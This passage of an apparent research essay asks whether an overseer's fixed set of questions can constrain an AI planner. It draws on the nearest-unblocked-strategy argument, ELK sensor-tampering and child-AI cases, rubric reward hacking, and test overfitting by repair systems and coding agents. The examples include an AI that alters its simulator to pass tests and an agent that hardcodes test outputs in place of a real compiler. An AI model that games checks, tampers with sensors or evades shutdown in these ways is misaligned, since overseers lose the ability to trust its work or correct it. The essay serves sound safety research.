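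A missed dimension provably never gets more effort than it would under the designers' ideal division, and it gets strictly less whenever the ideal division and the system's own division both give every dimension some effort. Suppose two equally important dimensions each have quality that grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only one of them, at its proper weight. The ideal division is 50% each. If the system puts weight λ on the evaluation and 1 − λ on the designers' goals, the missed dimension gets 20% of the effort at λ = 0.5 and about 1% at λ = 0.9. So a system that partly shares its designers' goals neglects unmeasured dimensions without necessarily driving them to their minimum.

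Wang and Huang also argue that a fixed evaluation falls behind as a system gains tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If a constant share of the pairs adds a new way for the work to go well or badly, the number of these ways grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. An evaluation budget that grows more slowly will cover a share of them that shrinks toward zero. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work, and counting these ways does not show how many of them matter much.

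They respond unconvincingly to the objection that one overall judgment of the system's work could cover all the interactions at once. They argue that a single score gives the system only one dimension of feedback and leaves the other dimensions uncontrolled. But the designers' own welfare in their model is a single number, and a score equal to it would reward every dimension correctly. A set of questions works better when more of the things people care about can change the answers, and a few broad questions may do better on this than many narrow ones.

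### Banning one plan at a time

An overseer who notices a harm can add a question about it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects such repairs to fail. As he describes in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if a search ranks plan X highest and someone adds a penalty that excludes X, the search may next return X′, the plan most like X that does not trigger the penalty.

In one example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. With more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers penalize this, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedule, and it plans to research a new one. They penalize the AI for forcing psychoactive drugs on people, and it considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying people to administer it, and then running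 advertisements that persuade people to take it voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later it finds a way to make human brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates, but by then it is too capable for the programmers to change its goal against its will.

Each penalty in the story appears to work until the AI's range of options grows. If an overseer adds a question and then sees a run of harmless plans, the planner may just not have found the next harmful one yet. That plan doesn't have to resemble the one it replaces. In the worked example with a million surviving plans, banning the top-ranked plan would lead the planner to choose the second, which would almost certainly be harmful too.

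Yudkowsky gives three preconditions for the problem. The system must choose plans for their consequences, or search in some other way that lets a close relative of a plan satisfy whatever criterion favored the original. The domain must be so rich that nobody can be sure they have described all the relevant relatives. And the system must lack an exact definition of what people value in that domain.

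Tic-tac-toe does not meet the richness condition, because a programmer who bans the center square can check the whole board and confirm that no other square is a close substitute. Chess is too large to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so nobody has to keep patching its rules for good play. Yudkowsky adds that a very weak early program might have been an exception. If it kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason, banning that move might have led it to throw the queen onto the left edge. A planner for the SmartVault meets all three preconditions, since it chooses plans for their consequences in a building with people in it, and nobody has an exact definition of an acceptable result.

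An honest reporter puts the overseer in a better position than the programmers in the story. If the overseer asks only whether a plan will pump the air out of the room, the planner may return a plan that fills the room with nitrogen. But the overseer can ask whether the guard will die, which excludes every method of killing the guard. Yudkowsky notes that the word "poisonous" stands for a very complicated set of molecules, which would be hard to specify in a penalty. A reporter that understands the word can apply it for the overseer. The closest permitted plan may now leave the guard alive but unconscious, so the overseer still has to think of that possibility, though not of every gas that could cause it.

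Evidence that searches behave this way is mostly anecdotal. Yudkowsky points to businesses that respond to a new law by adopting a practice just outside its wording, though he concedes that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for algorithms. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, an essay that asks whether an AI could learn further restrictions from examples of patches, gave an example from AI. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame, and when a rule change blocked one, it found a similar one. According to the commenter, this happened several times.

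A commenter on Yudkowsky's article agreed with its reasoning but doubted that it described a problem anyone would face. The commenter thought developers were unlikely to build systems that maximize something while an improvised penalty rules out some bad solutions, because such systems look "totally doomed". Yudkowsky replied that they might really disagree about whether advanced systems will take the maximum of anything over a rich space, and he expected even the commenter's preferred designs to do so at some point. The vetting loop fits the commenter's description fairly closely, with the battery in place of the penalty. If the commenter is right, that is a reason not to rely on a fixed battery to constrain a powerful search.

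Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, formalize a similar worry as a theorem. They imagine an AI that maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes, and creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could rule out any single failure like this once they had identified it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many to list in advance.

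Marklund and colleagues measure the difficulty in bits of information about what the designers want. A safe objective has to pick out safe outcomes, and enough of them that at least one is achievable in whatever environment the AI encounters. Suppose, in the simplest version of their model, that one outcome in a thousand is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, and the designers want a safe result at least half the time. The theorem then requires about four million bits, or half a megabyte. This is much more information than a list of a hundred questions contains, but much less than the data used to train a language model. For a realistic coding agent, they suggest that the designers might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes, each of which could take terabytes to describe.

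These figures depend on an assumption that suits a list of banned outcomes better than a list of questions. The main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good or bad reveals nothing about any other, but the question "Will anyone die?" sorts an enormous number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups whose outcomes are all equally good, and argue that the requirement stays very large if similar outcomes are about equally achievable. The extension still assumes that knowing about one group reveals nothing about another, and they leave other forms of generalization to future work. Their result is strong evidence against listing bad outcomes one at a time, but it does not settle how much a well-chosen set of broad questions could cover.

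## True answers that leave the danger out

How much a broad set of questions can cover depends partly on why some questions are missing. Often nobody has thought of the danger. But an overseer can also ask about the right thing and get an honest "yes" that carries no information, because the predictor no longer tracks it.

### The fusion generator

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth imagines asking GPT-N, a hypothetical future language model, to design a fusion power generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, and the user builds the generator, powers a house with it and shares the plans online. Soon people everywhere have cheap, clean electricity. But the design is also easy to turn into a bomb. Someone will eventually work this out, and then anyone will be able to build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

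The user asked for a working generator and got one, so GPT-N's answer was honest, although it left out that the design converts easily into a bomb. GPT-N would have disclosed this if the user had asked, but it had no reason to otherwise.

Wentworth compares such an AI to a table saw, which is safe only if its operator uses it safely. A table saw's dangers are fairly obvious, but people want powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, where they are least likely to know what to ask. Restricting the AI to actions that people can undo would not help here, because nobody can take back plans that are already online.

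One commenter thought this too obvious to be worth saying, since nothing is inherently safe, not even a knife, and the usual argument for AI systems that act as tools is only that they don't optimize against their users. Wentworth replied with a story about an airplane, possibly the B-52, whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until someone put a little rubber wheel on its lever. Designers who deal with a hazard themselves risk getting it wrong once, but if they leave it to the users, someone takes that risk every time they use the system.

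The commenter found this clearer but still too strong, because accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learn how accidents happen. If the risk falls fast enough, the total stays small even over a very long time. For example, a constant risk of 1% a year gives about a 63% chance of disaster over a century, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. This is a good reply for accidents that people survive and study, but it is less reassuring about garage warheads, where the first few accidents could do enormous damage.

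Another commenter argued that the story is about misuse, not misalignment. On this view, the AI did what its user wanted, and the trouble came from making a dangerous technology available to everyone, so the remedy is to control who can use the model. Wentworth had responded to a similar suggestion by saying that restricting access is necessary but not enough. A small group of well-meaning users could still ask for a generator, fail to ask about bombs, and publish the design. The person who builds the warhead misuses the design, but the overseer has already made a mistake by approving its release.

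In this story, GPT-N produces one design without searching for a plan that passes a list of questions, and a human engineer could have made the same mistake. Suppose a planner compares thousands of working designs and ranks them by cost and simplicity. If the features that make a generator hard to convert are expensive, convertible designs will tend to rank higher, and a longer search will return one more often. If nearly every cheap fusion design converts easily, searching adds very little danger, because the first design is already dangerous. An overseer who asks whether a design converts *easily* may only lead the planner to one that takes a month of work to convert, an example of what Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked strategy.

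The example is easier for the overseer than it looks, because the connection between fusion and bombs is well known. One commenter thought gene editing to create pathogens would be a much easier path to a weapon of mass destruction. If the battery included the question "Could someone use this to kill a large number of people?" for every plan, it would cover both cases without anyone having to think of fusion or pathogens.

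### Questions about things the predictor no longer tracks

*Is ELK enough?*, an essay based on joint work with Wentworth, Alex Flint and Rob Miles, describes two cases where the overseer does ask about the danger. The essay's question is whether the overseer of the SmartVault would always know where the diamond is if somebody solved the 2021 report's problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

In the "matrix" case, the plan feeds false data to every sensor in the building. The sensors show whatever they would have shown if the system had done nothing, and no later step undoes the tampering. The rest of the plan can be anything, including letting a robber leave with the diamond.

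The predictor only has to predict the sensor data. Once the tampering is permanent, the real diamond no longer affects the data, so an efficient predictor can stop tracking it. The predictor still has to track the imaginary diamond in the false footage, and it can reuse the part of its model that used to represent the real one. When the overseer asks, "Is the diamond in the vault?" the reporter bases its answer on the imaginary diamond, the only one left in the predictor's model, and answers yes even if the real diamond is gone.

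This answer is arguably honest, because the predictor has no information about where the real diamond is and so doesn't clearly know a better answer. One could object that "I don't know" would be clearly better, since the predictor knows the footage is false. Asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors would expose the plan. The predictor must still represent the tampering, because it can ignore the real diamond only as long as the false data continues.

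In the "child AI" case, the plan builds a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what the child AI will do, but it can predict that the sensors will look as if nothing had happened. The essay compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you can't predict his next move but can predict that you will lose. An efficient predictor may then stop tracking the vault as soon as the child AI exists. The answer to the question about the diamond is again yes, and the answer to the question about tampering may be no, although the essay presents this as less certain. The overseer would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that *could* tamper with the sensors.

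An overseer who wants to know about a diamond has to ask about sensors, then about successor AIs, and perhaps then about something else, which the essay calls a disturbing pattern. The essay claims only that such predictors are possible, slightly more efficient, and perfectly accurate about the sensors, not that they are likely. That is enough to be a problem for ARC, which wants methods that work in the worst case. The essay also acknowledges that at every step there seems to be some question that would reveal the problem.

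Two steps are weak evidence for an endless regress, and one question may be enough to end this one. In both cases, the predictor can ignore the real diamond only because it has computed that the sensor data will be the same wherever the diamond is. So the overseer could ask whether the data would look any different if the diamond were gone. The honest answer is no for both the matrix plan and the child AI plan. It should also be no for any further plan of this kind, because the predictor's shortcut depends on the data being the same.

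This works for the diamond because a camera normally points at it. It would not work for a guard in a corridor without sensors, because the guard's death might not affect the data under any plan. A predictor that has learned only to predict the sensors may have no model of that guard, and adding a question to the battery won't give it one. The developers would have to train the predictor on data that depends on what happens in the corridor.

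Search makes the matrix case worse. Tampering with every sensor at once can spoil the answers to every question about what happens afterward. If the overseer forgets to ask about tampering, even a hundred careful questions about the vault and the people in it may not rule out any plan that starts this way, leaving the planner free to choose among them.

### Asking one question that covers everything

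Another way to stop the regress is to ask about the outcome as a whole. In a comment on *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), an essay Wentworth posted as johnswentworth, Buck suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people will be happy with the results of the action it has just proposed.

Wentworth gave three reasons for doubt. Large organizations might never ask the question. Nobody knows how to train an AI to answer it from its own knowledge of the world, although an honest reporter would remove part of this difficulty. And the question can miss serious harms, because people can be happy with an outcome whose worst effects they never notice. Wentworth compared the overseers to protesters who hold a rally while their opponent quietly meets the one or two officials who will make the decision. The opponent doesn't need to deceive the protesters,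 because they aren't watching those meetings.

An overseer could close this gap by asking whether people would be happy if they understood everything that was going to happen. But this question has no unambiguous answer that the predictor knows, so the honesty standard doesn't clearly cover it. The same problem arises if the overseer asks the AI which questions to ask. Wentworth argued that overseers could check its answer only if they already knew what to look for.

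Buck disagreed mainly about how the danger would arise. People will be trying to notice if an AI is gaining power, so an AI that succeeds has probably thought about how to keep them from noticing. Buck thought an AI was much less likely to take over as a side effect of doing something else. If Buck is right, most of the risk comes from systems that mean to deceive, and a true answer to the wrong question is a smaller worry. Wentworth expected AI to be so much more capable than people that it would have little reason to pay attention to them.

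### Whether the reporter has access to the planner

One commenter on *Is ELK enough?* raised a different objection. An honest AI can give uninformative or false answers about things it doesn't know, the commenter wrote, but it can't use information it doesn't have to turn against its overseers. The commenter asked how these stories could then lead to disaster.

The essay's author replied that the planner and the predictor were supposed to be separate systems, so the planner could prepare the betrayal while the predictor had no information about it. The commenter was instead imagining one large network that does most of the computation, with three small parts at the end that use the results, one to predict, one to plan, and one to report. The planner's relevant information would then be in the shared network, where the reporter could use it. Developers could also feed the planner's internal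 activity directly into the reporter.

The author agreed that the two cases would not really apply to this design, and now described the essay as showing how hard ELK is without access to the planner. But the 2021 report never says that such access is necessary. So overseers must either make sure they can train or observe the planner, or deal with the regress.

Someone else asked why a planner would favor secretly bad plans if it chooses them based on the reporter's answers. They had understood the classic design as a search for the plan that the reporter rates most likely to keep the diamond safe, using brute force in the simplest case. The first commenter thought a separate planner was "so obviously doomed", at least in the worst case, because the planner has information about how and why it chose a plan that the predictor lacks. Similarly, plagiarism is easy to commit but hard to detect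 from the finished text alone.

Both seem right about different planners. If the planner has reasons for preferring a plan, access to its computation lets the reporter answer questions about those reasons, such as whether the planner expects the child AI to steal the diamond. A brute-force search has no such reasons for the reporter to find, even when it returns a plan that suffocates a guard. Access to the planner therefore helps against deliberate betrayal but does little about the selection effect.

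### The case that narrow questions are enough

Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that asking narrow questions would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They argued that people don't need to ask an AI whether the far future will be good. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hardest questions to their future selves.

They also expect safety questions to be fairly easy as long as things are going well. In a good future, it will be obvious that people are alive, healthy and happy. If the answer becomes ambiguous, something has already gone wrong, so the overseer can reject the plan without settling the philosophical question.

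A second kind of question asks *why* things look normal. People on camera might look healthy because they are healthy. They might also be moving pictures, automata, actors playing happy people, or the original people with tiny machines controlling some of their neurons. In these other cases, the usual causes don't explain what the camera shows, and things look normal only because someone has worked hard to make them look that way. The reporter doesn't have to explain the trick, and it can even say that the result came about by chance, as long as it doesn't claim that the normal explanation holds when it doesn't.

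Checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason works well in the matrix case, where the footage is false. However, it misses some ordinary harms. If a plan pumps the air out of the vault with a guard inside, the diamond still appears for the normal reason, because it is still there. The overseer also needs to ask about people's safety to find out that the guard is in danger.

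The test can also reject good plans. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the report, considers an AI that has learned only from periods when nobody tried to rob the vault. If a robber then appears and the AI stops the theft with a clever new defense, the diamond is safe for an unusual reason, and the test may flag the defense as readily as it would flag tampering. This is a problem for an overseer whose planner searches widely, since much of the reason to search is to find clever new plans.

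One possible fix uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody attempts a theft or the AI stops one, both readings look normal because the diamond is safe. A thief has to fool the camera and the plate separately. The overseer can therefore check whether the two readings share their usual cause, even if something new happened earlier in the chain of causes. ARC put this idea mostly on hold until it had a better account of what counts as an explanation, and it has since dropped most of the 2021 report's other approaches. According to *Returning to ARC*, by ARC's returning executive director, the organization now works mainly on finding explanations of what happens inside neural networks and using them to detect misalignment.

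### How people could defer to their future selves

Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to use narrow answers to choose actions through a chain of delegation. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock a door. A person compares two possible versions of themselves tomorrow, one for each choice, using honest answers about what happened to each. If one ate and the other missed a meal, the person would probably rather hand decisions to the one who ate. That future person makes a similar choice about who comes next, and so on for a long time. The AI predicts all of these choices and takes the action it expects the last person in the chain to like best.

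Each person in the chain has to judge only a short stretch of events, but the last person may understand things that nobody understands today. In effect, people who have lived with the consequences can add questions to the battery, which could reveal the danger of the fusion generator even if nobody thought to ask about bombs. If the predictor can foresee that people will learn to convert the design into a bomb, it can also foresee that later generations will wish nobody had released it.

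They acknowledge that the proposal is rough, and they state the four assumptions it rests on. All four look different when a planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted approval.

One assumption is that it is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while an AI pursues complicated plans to gain influence on their behalf. If so, a plan gains little by neglecting safety, and optimization favors such neglect much less strongly. But this assumption covers safety and happiness, which the overseer already asks about. It doesn't show that other things people care about are easy to protect.

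The report also assumes that people would accept AI systems that cover the basics and mostly wait for instructions about the rest, and that covering the basics is compatible with gathering resources. But the questions may cover only some people's basics. For simplicity, the report describes an AI that acts for one person, and it says the discussion carries over almost word for word to groups. A planner that serves one person could gather resources in ways that harm everyone else, and that person's tomorrow would still look fine. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the easiest resources to take may belong to people whom no question mentions, so the questions would have to cover everyone the plan could affect.

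The third assumption is that the AI can reason about what people want, and about what future people will say, at least as well as Christiano and colleagues do in their report. They point out that this doesn't require detailed predictions, since the AI mainly needs to know that future people will want to be alive and in control of resources. The assumption is reasonable for a single plan, but a planner that compares many plans by predicted approval will tend to choose ones where the prediction is too favorable, and an honest reporter will pass on the predictor's mistakes along with its knowledge.

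In a comment on Wentworth's 2022 essay, leogao described a deliberate version of this problem. If an AI knows that its overseers will shut it down when they learn what its plan will do, it has an incentive to find plans whose harm it cannot foresee itself. A search can arrive at the same plans without that incentive, because the questions reject only plans with foreseeable harms.

Finally, they assume that the people in the chain are basically reasonable. Small errors at each step could still lead the chain somewhere bad, but they regard this risk as essentially inevitable, since people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow. The comparison is fair for ordinary life but weaker when a planner picks one tomorrow out of thousands, because in ordinary life days aren't selected for how much they will please the people who come later.

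### Subtle manipulation

Christiano and colleagues admit that narrow questions would miss some dangers. A person looking at their next 24 hours can tell whether they will eat and whether anyone will shoot them. They can't necessarily tell whether a clever talker will lead them to a view they wouldn't really endorse, or whether a virus will slowly change their values. An honest reporter may attribute the change to chance, because narrow elicitation doesn't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons the person can't understand.

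One example is a ten-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong. If the AI judges outcomes by what the viewer eventually concludes, it has no reason to warn anyone about the advertisement.

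Narrow questions that would reveal the omitted danger are hard to find, so one proposal is to change who does the judging. Under this proposal, the AI would average the judgments of all the possible future selves who seem equally good to the person today. For example, a person about to watch an advertisement has no strong preference among the many they might see, and almost all of the people they might become after watching would consider a future devoted to paperclips pretty bad.

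Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements, and only one has this effect. The 999 unaffected viewers each give a paperclip future 0 points and an ordinary future 10, while the affected viewer gives the paperclip future 100 and the ordinary future 0. If the AI consults only the affected viewer, the paperclip future wins 100 to 0. If it averages over all 1,000 viewers, the ordinary future wins 9.99 to 0.1.

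This repair responds to search more directly than anything else in the report's proposal. A planner that searches all 1,000 advertisements for the one that produces the most satisfied viewer will find the manipulative one. Averaging gives the viewer of that advertisement the same small weight they had before the search. The repair relies on manipulation being rare by default and happening only when someone chooses their actions very carefully.

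Rare conditions can also be good, however. Suppose most possible mixtures of gases in the air would drive people mad, too gradually for anyone to notice. Ordinary air would then be the exception, and averaging over all the mixtures would give more weight to the judgments of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI depart from the average to favor conditions similar to those people are adapted to, though someone still has to recognize which changes in conditions matter.

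Averaging corrects for a planner that has changed the judges' minds, but it also does nothing about a harm that nobody ever discovers. If a plan kills a guard and no possible judge would learn of it, the death affects none of their judgments and so doesn't affect the average.

An AI might also find it easier to make future people content than to gain anything useful for them. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose that the people living in a possible future should not be the ones who judge it. Someone in a different future would evaluate it by asking the present AI about it, so making its residents easy to please would not improve the evaluation. They think this basic idea can probably work, despite serious complications, including that the judges may want different things from the people whose lives they are judging.

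Outside attackers are harder to deal with. To protect the viewer from the marketer, the AI must consider advertisements that the marketer could have chosen but didn't, and predict what the viewer would have believed after seeing each one. An AI already makes such predictions when it compares its own possible actions, but it may know about the marketer only in general terms and be unable to list the marketer's options. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could get these predictions from an AI, and thought it fairly plausible that the problem would remain open even after someone had trained an honest reporter.

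## Evidence from rubrics and test suites

Nobody has tried a battery with a reporter known to be honest, but developers already optimize AI systems against other fixed sets of questions. They train language models to meet written criteria, and they let coding agents revise a program until it passes a set of tests. Researchers can then count the faults that the criteria or tests missed.

### Rubrics as batteries

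A *rubric* is a list of criteria for scoring a response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge, often another language model, scores the response on each criterion and the weighted sum becomes the reward. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first two, it gets 8 points out of 10. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

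The criteria correspond to the battery, the judge to the reporter, and the training process to an optimizer that receives the verdict. The match is close but not exact. The judge makes mistakes, and it reads a finished answer rather than a prediction of what a plan would do. Training also changes the system that writes the answers instead of choosing among finished ones. A response earns points for every criterion it meets, so the optimization pressure comes from the questions themselves rather than from a separate task score.

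The most detailed measurements come from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, which stayed the same throughout training. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt without seeing the rubric, a judge scored them, and training favored the higher-scoring ones.

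In each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, only for evaluation. On individual criteria, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority about 92% of the time in both subjects. The weak judge agreed with it 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science.

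This design separates two kinds of failure. If the training judge credits a criterion and the panel rejects it for the same response, the judge probably made an error. If the panel prefers one response when using the rubric and a different one without it, the rubric is probably missing something. With an honest reporter, only the second kind of failure would remain.

### Errors by the judge

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward kept climbing while the panel's score leveled off. Repeating the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave a similar rise, so the problem was not limited to a small model.

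With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Both judges made almost the same kinds of errors. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors.

The results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The original model scored 0.214. Training with the weak judge raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

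Using a stronger judge therefore fixed most of the problems that better judging could be expected to fix. If the rubrics had covered everything that mattered, the model trained with the strong judge should have been clearly better than the original.

### Gaps in the rubric

A panel of three models compared the original model's answers with those of the model trained on medical prompts with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The same three models made both judgments, so differences in the judges' ability cannot explain the reversal.

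Without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that the criteria mostly rewarded answers for including specific content. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a list of three symptoms or a particular fact, while 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other undesirable content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6%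 to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

Safety is the clearest example. Some criteria required a disclaimer, such as advice to see a doctor. The model met 25.6% of these criteria before training and 60.4% afterward, yet its safety rating fell slightly. An overseer who looked only at the disclaimers would have concluded that safety had improved greatly.

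The rubrics did contain some criteria about errors, but these carried little weight, so this is not quite a pure case of unasked harm. With a battery, an overseer could reject an answer outright based on a single question about false medical claims, however complete the answer was. The evidence therefore applies most directly to overseers who add up the answers to their questions into a score.

Part of the fall in the factual correctness rating may reflect longer answers. Judges were told to base the rating on the number of false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. As the model met more presence criteria, it made more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims did not rise. A patient could still be worse off with more false claims to act on, even if the answer also contained more true ones.

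A stronger judge reduced the damage. In a comparison of all four runs, it cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the model trained with the stronger judge won only 37.6% of comparisons against the original when judged without the rubric.

A second rubric didn't reveal the problem either. On HealthBench prompts, the trained model's rubric score rose by almost half, while its overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link this smaller fall to HealthBench's better balance, since 22.5% of its weight is on criteria that check for something's absence. But the model had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so their balance can't explain why the ratings given without them fell less. The prompts themselves may have led to shorter answers, since length grew by a factor of only 1.7 on them.

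They also proposed a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They measured how likely the model was to write certain answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's score peaked, so developers could have used it to decide when to stop training. With the strong judge, the difference kept shrinking until training ended, even though the panel preferred the original model when it judged without the rubric. A signal built from the rubric can detect that a model has stopped learning to meet the criteria, but not that the criteria are incomplete.

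All these verdicts come from language models. On a separate set of answers, the panel's members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human experts usually agree with each other, but that test covered individual criteria, not overall preferences. Each setting had only one training run. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their explanation as correlational, and suggest testing it by changing the weights, adding criteria against particular errors, or revising rubrics during training. The losses were in quality, with longer and less accurate answers, which is a very different kind of failure from a plan that kills a guard.

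### Automated program repair

Software test results are closer to honest answers than a language-model judge's verdicts are. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. If the test is written properly, its result is correct for that input, though it may reveal nothing about other inputs.

Well before language models wrote much code, researchers found that automated search could produce programs that passed their tests without being correct. In the early 2010s, systems such as GenProg repaired programs by trying many small changes and keeping one that made every test pass. GenProg's developers reported fixing 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined its 414 patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found that 304 didn't produce the right output even on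 the tests' own inputs. Faulty test scripts had accepted them, often because the scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code.

That part was a failure of the judge. But of the 110 patches that actually passed, only 5 were correct, and 104 just deleted some of the program's functionality. Often only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature was enough to pass.

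Deletion could cause serious unasked harm. In libtiff, an image-handling library, a check against integer overflow was triggering when it shouldn't. The tests included a case of this but none where the check was needed. The patches removed the check, which reopened a known security hole that could let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed each bad patch and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found no patches, correct or incorrect. The 13 new patches look like an example of Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, but the final run shows that such a sequence can end when the search has few options. GenProg probably couldn't reach a correct patch for most of the defects. A newer system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have produced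 only 3 of those patches.

In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the effect in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, using 998 faulty homework programs from a beginners' course and two independent test suites for each program. The repair systems had to pass tests written by the instructor. They then ran the patched programs on a second suite, generated mostly by software, that the systems had never used. The median GenProg patch passed all the instructor's tests, by construction, but only 75% of the held-out ones. If a program already passed most of its tests, repair was more likely to break something than to fix it.

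More tests helped, since the repair systems' patches did worse on the held-out suite when the systems had only a quarter, half or three quarters of the instructor's tests. The source of the tests mattered too. Patches built to pass the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built to pass the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. But the students also overfit, and neither repair system did significantly better than they did. The students had never seen the tests and knew only how many their program passed, but their grade depended on that number.

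### Coding agents and hidden tests

Language models write much better patches than GenProg did, but there is still a gap between passing the tests and being correct. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) connects the 2015 work with SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, and cites an analysis in which wrong patches inflated success rates by 6.2 percentage points on average. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) made a larger correction in *SWE-ABS*. They strengthened the tests by targeting code that the existing ones didn't reach and by writing plausible but wrong patches for the new tests to catch. About one in five previously passing patches then failed, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

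These figures show that the tests missed faults, but not that optimizing against the tests made faults more common. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*. They had a language model propose a patch for each of 449 issues and generated a test from each issue's description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 21.8% of those failed the hidden tests. When a patch did not pass the generated test, the model could revise it up to 15 times. Another 22 patches then passed, and 14 of them (64%) failed the hidden tests. GPT-4o's failure rates were 33% before revision and 59% among the revised patches.

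One of the issues was that Django, a framework for building websites, displayed certain data in the wrong format. The generated test checked one simple example. The revised patch converted the data to the right format and returned an empty placeholder if the conversion failed. It passed the visible test, but the hidden tests included a value that could not be converted. The page should have shown this value as plain text, but the patch made it disappear.

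Revising each rejected patch until it passes is much like sending a rejected plan back to the planner. The higher failure rate is consistent with the selection effect, though the revised patches were also for issues the model had already found hard. Keeping the test secret did not help much. When Claude learned only whether it had passed, 8 of the 14 revised patches that passed the generated test failed the hidden tests. The sample is small, but the results suggest that repeated verdicts can cause overfitting even if the questions stay secret.

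*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 much larger tasks, from writing a small data parser to writing a whole operating system. The agents could run visible tests of single features, while hidden tests combined the same features. The hidden tests added no new requirements, because the written specification already required the features to work together. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores varied widely, and among the worst tenth of runs it tended to grow by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

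In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler, and a search program kept whichever version did best on the visible tests. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version contained no compiler. The agent had used an existing compiler to compute the correct outputs for the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The search chose this version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

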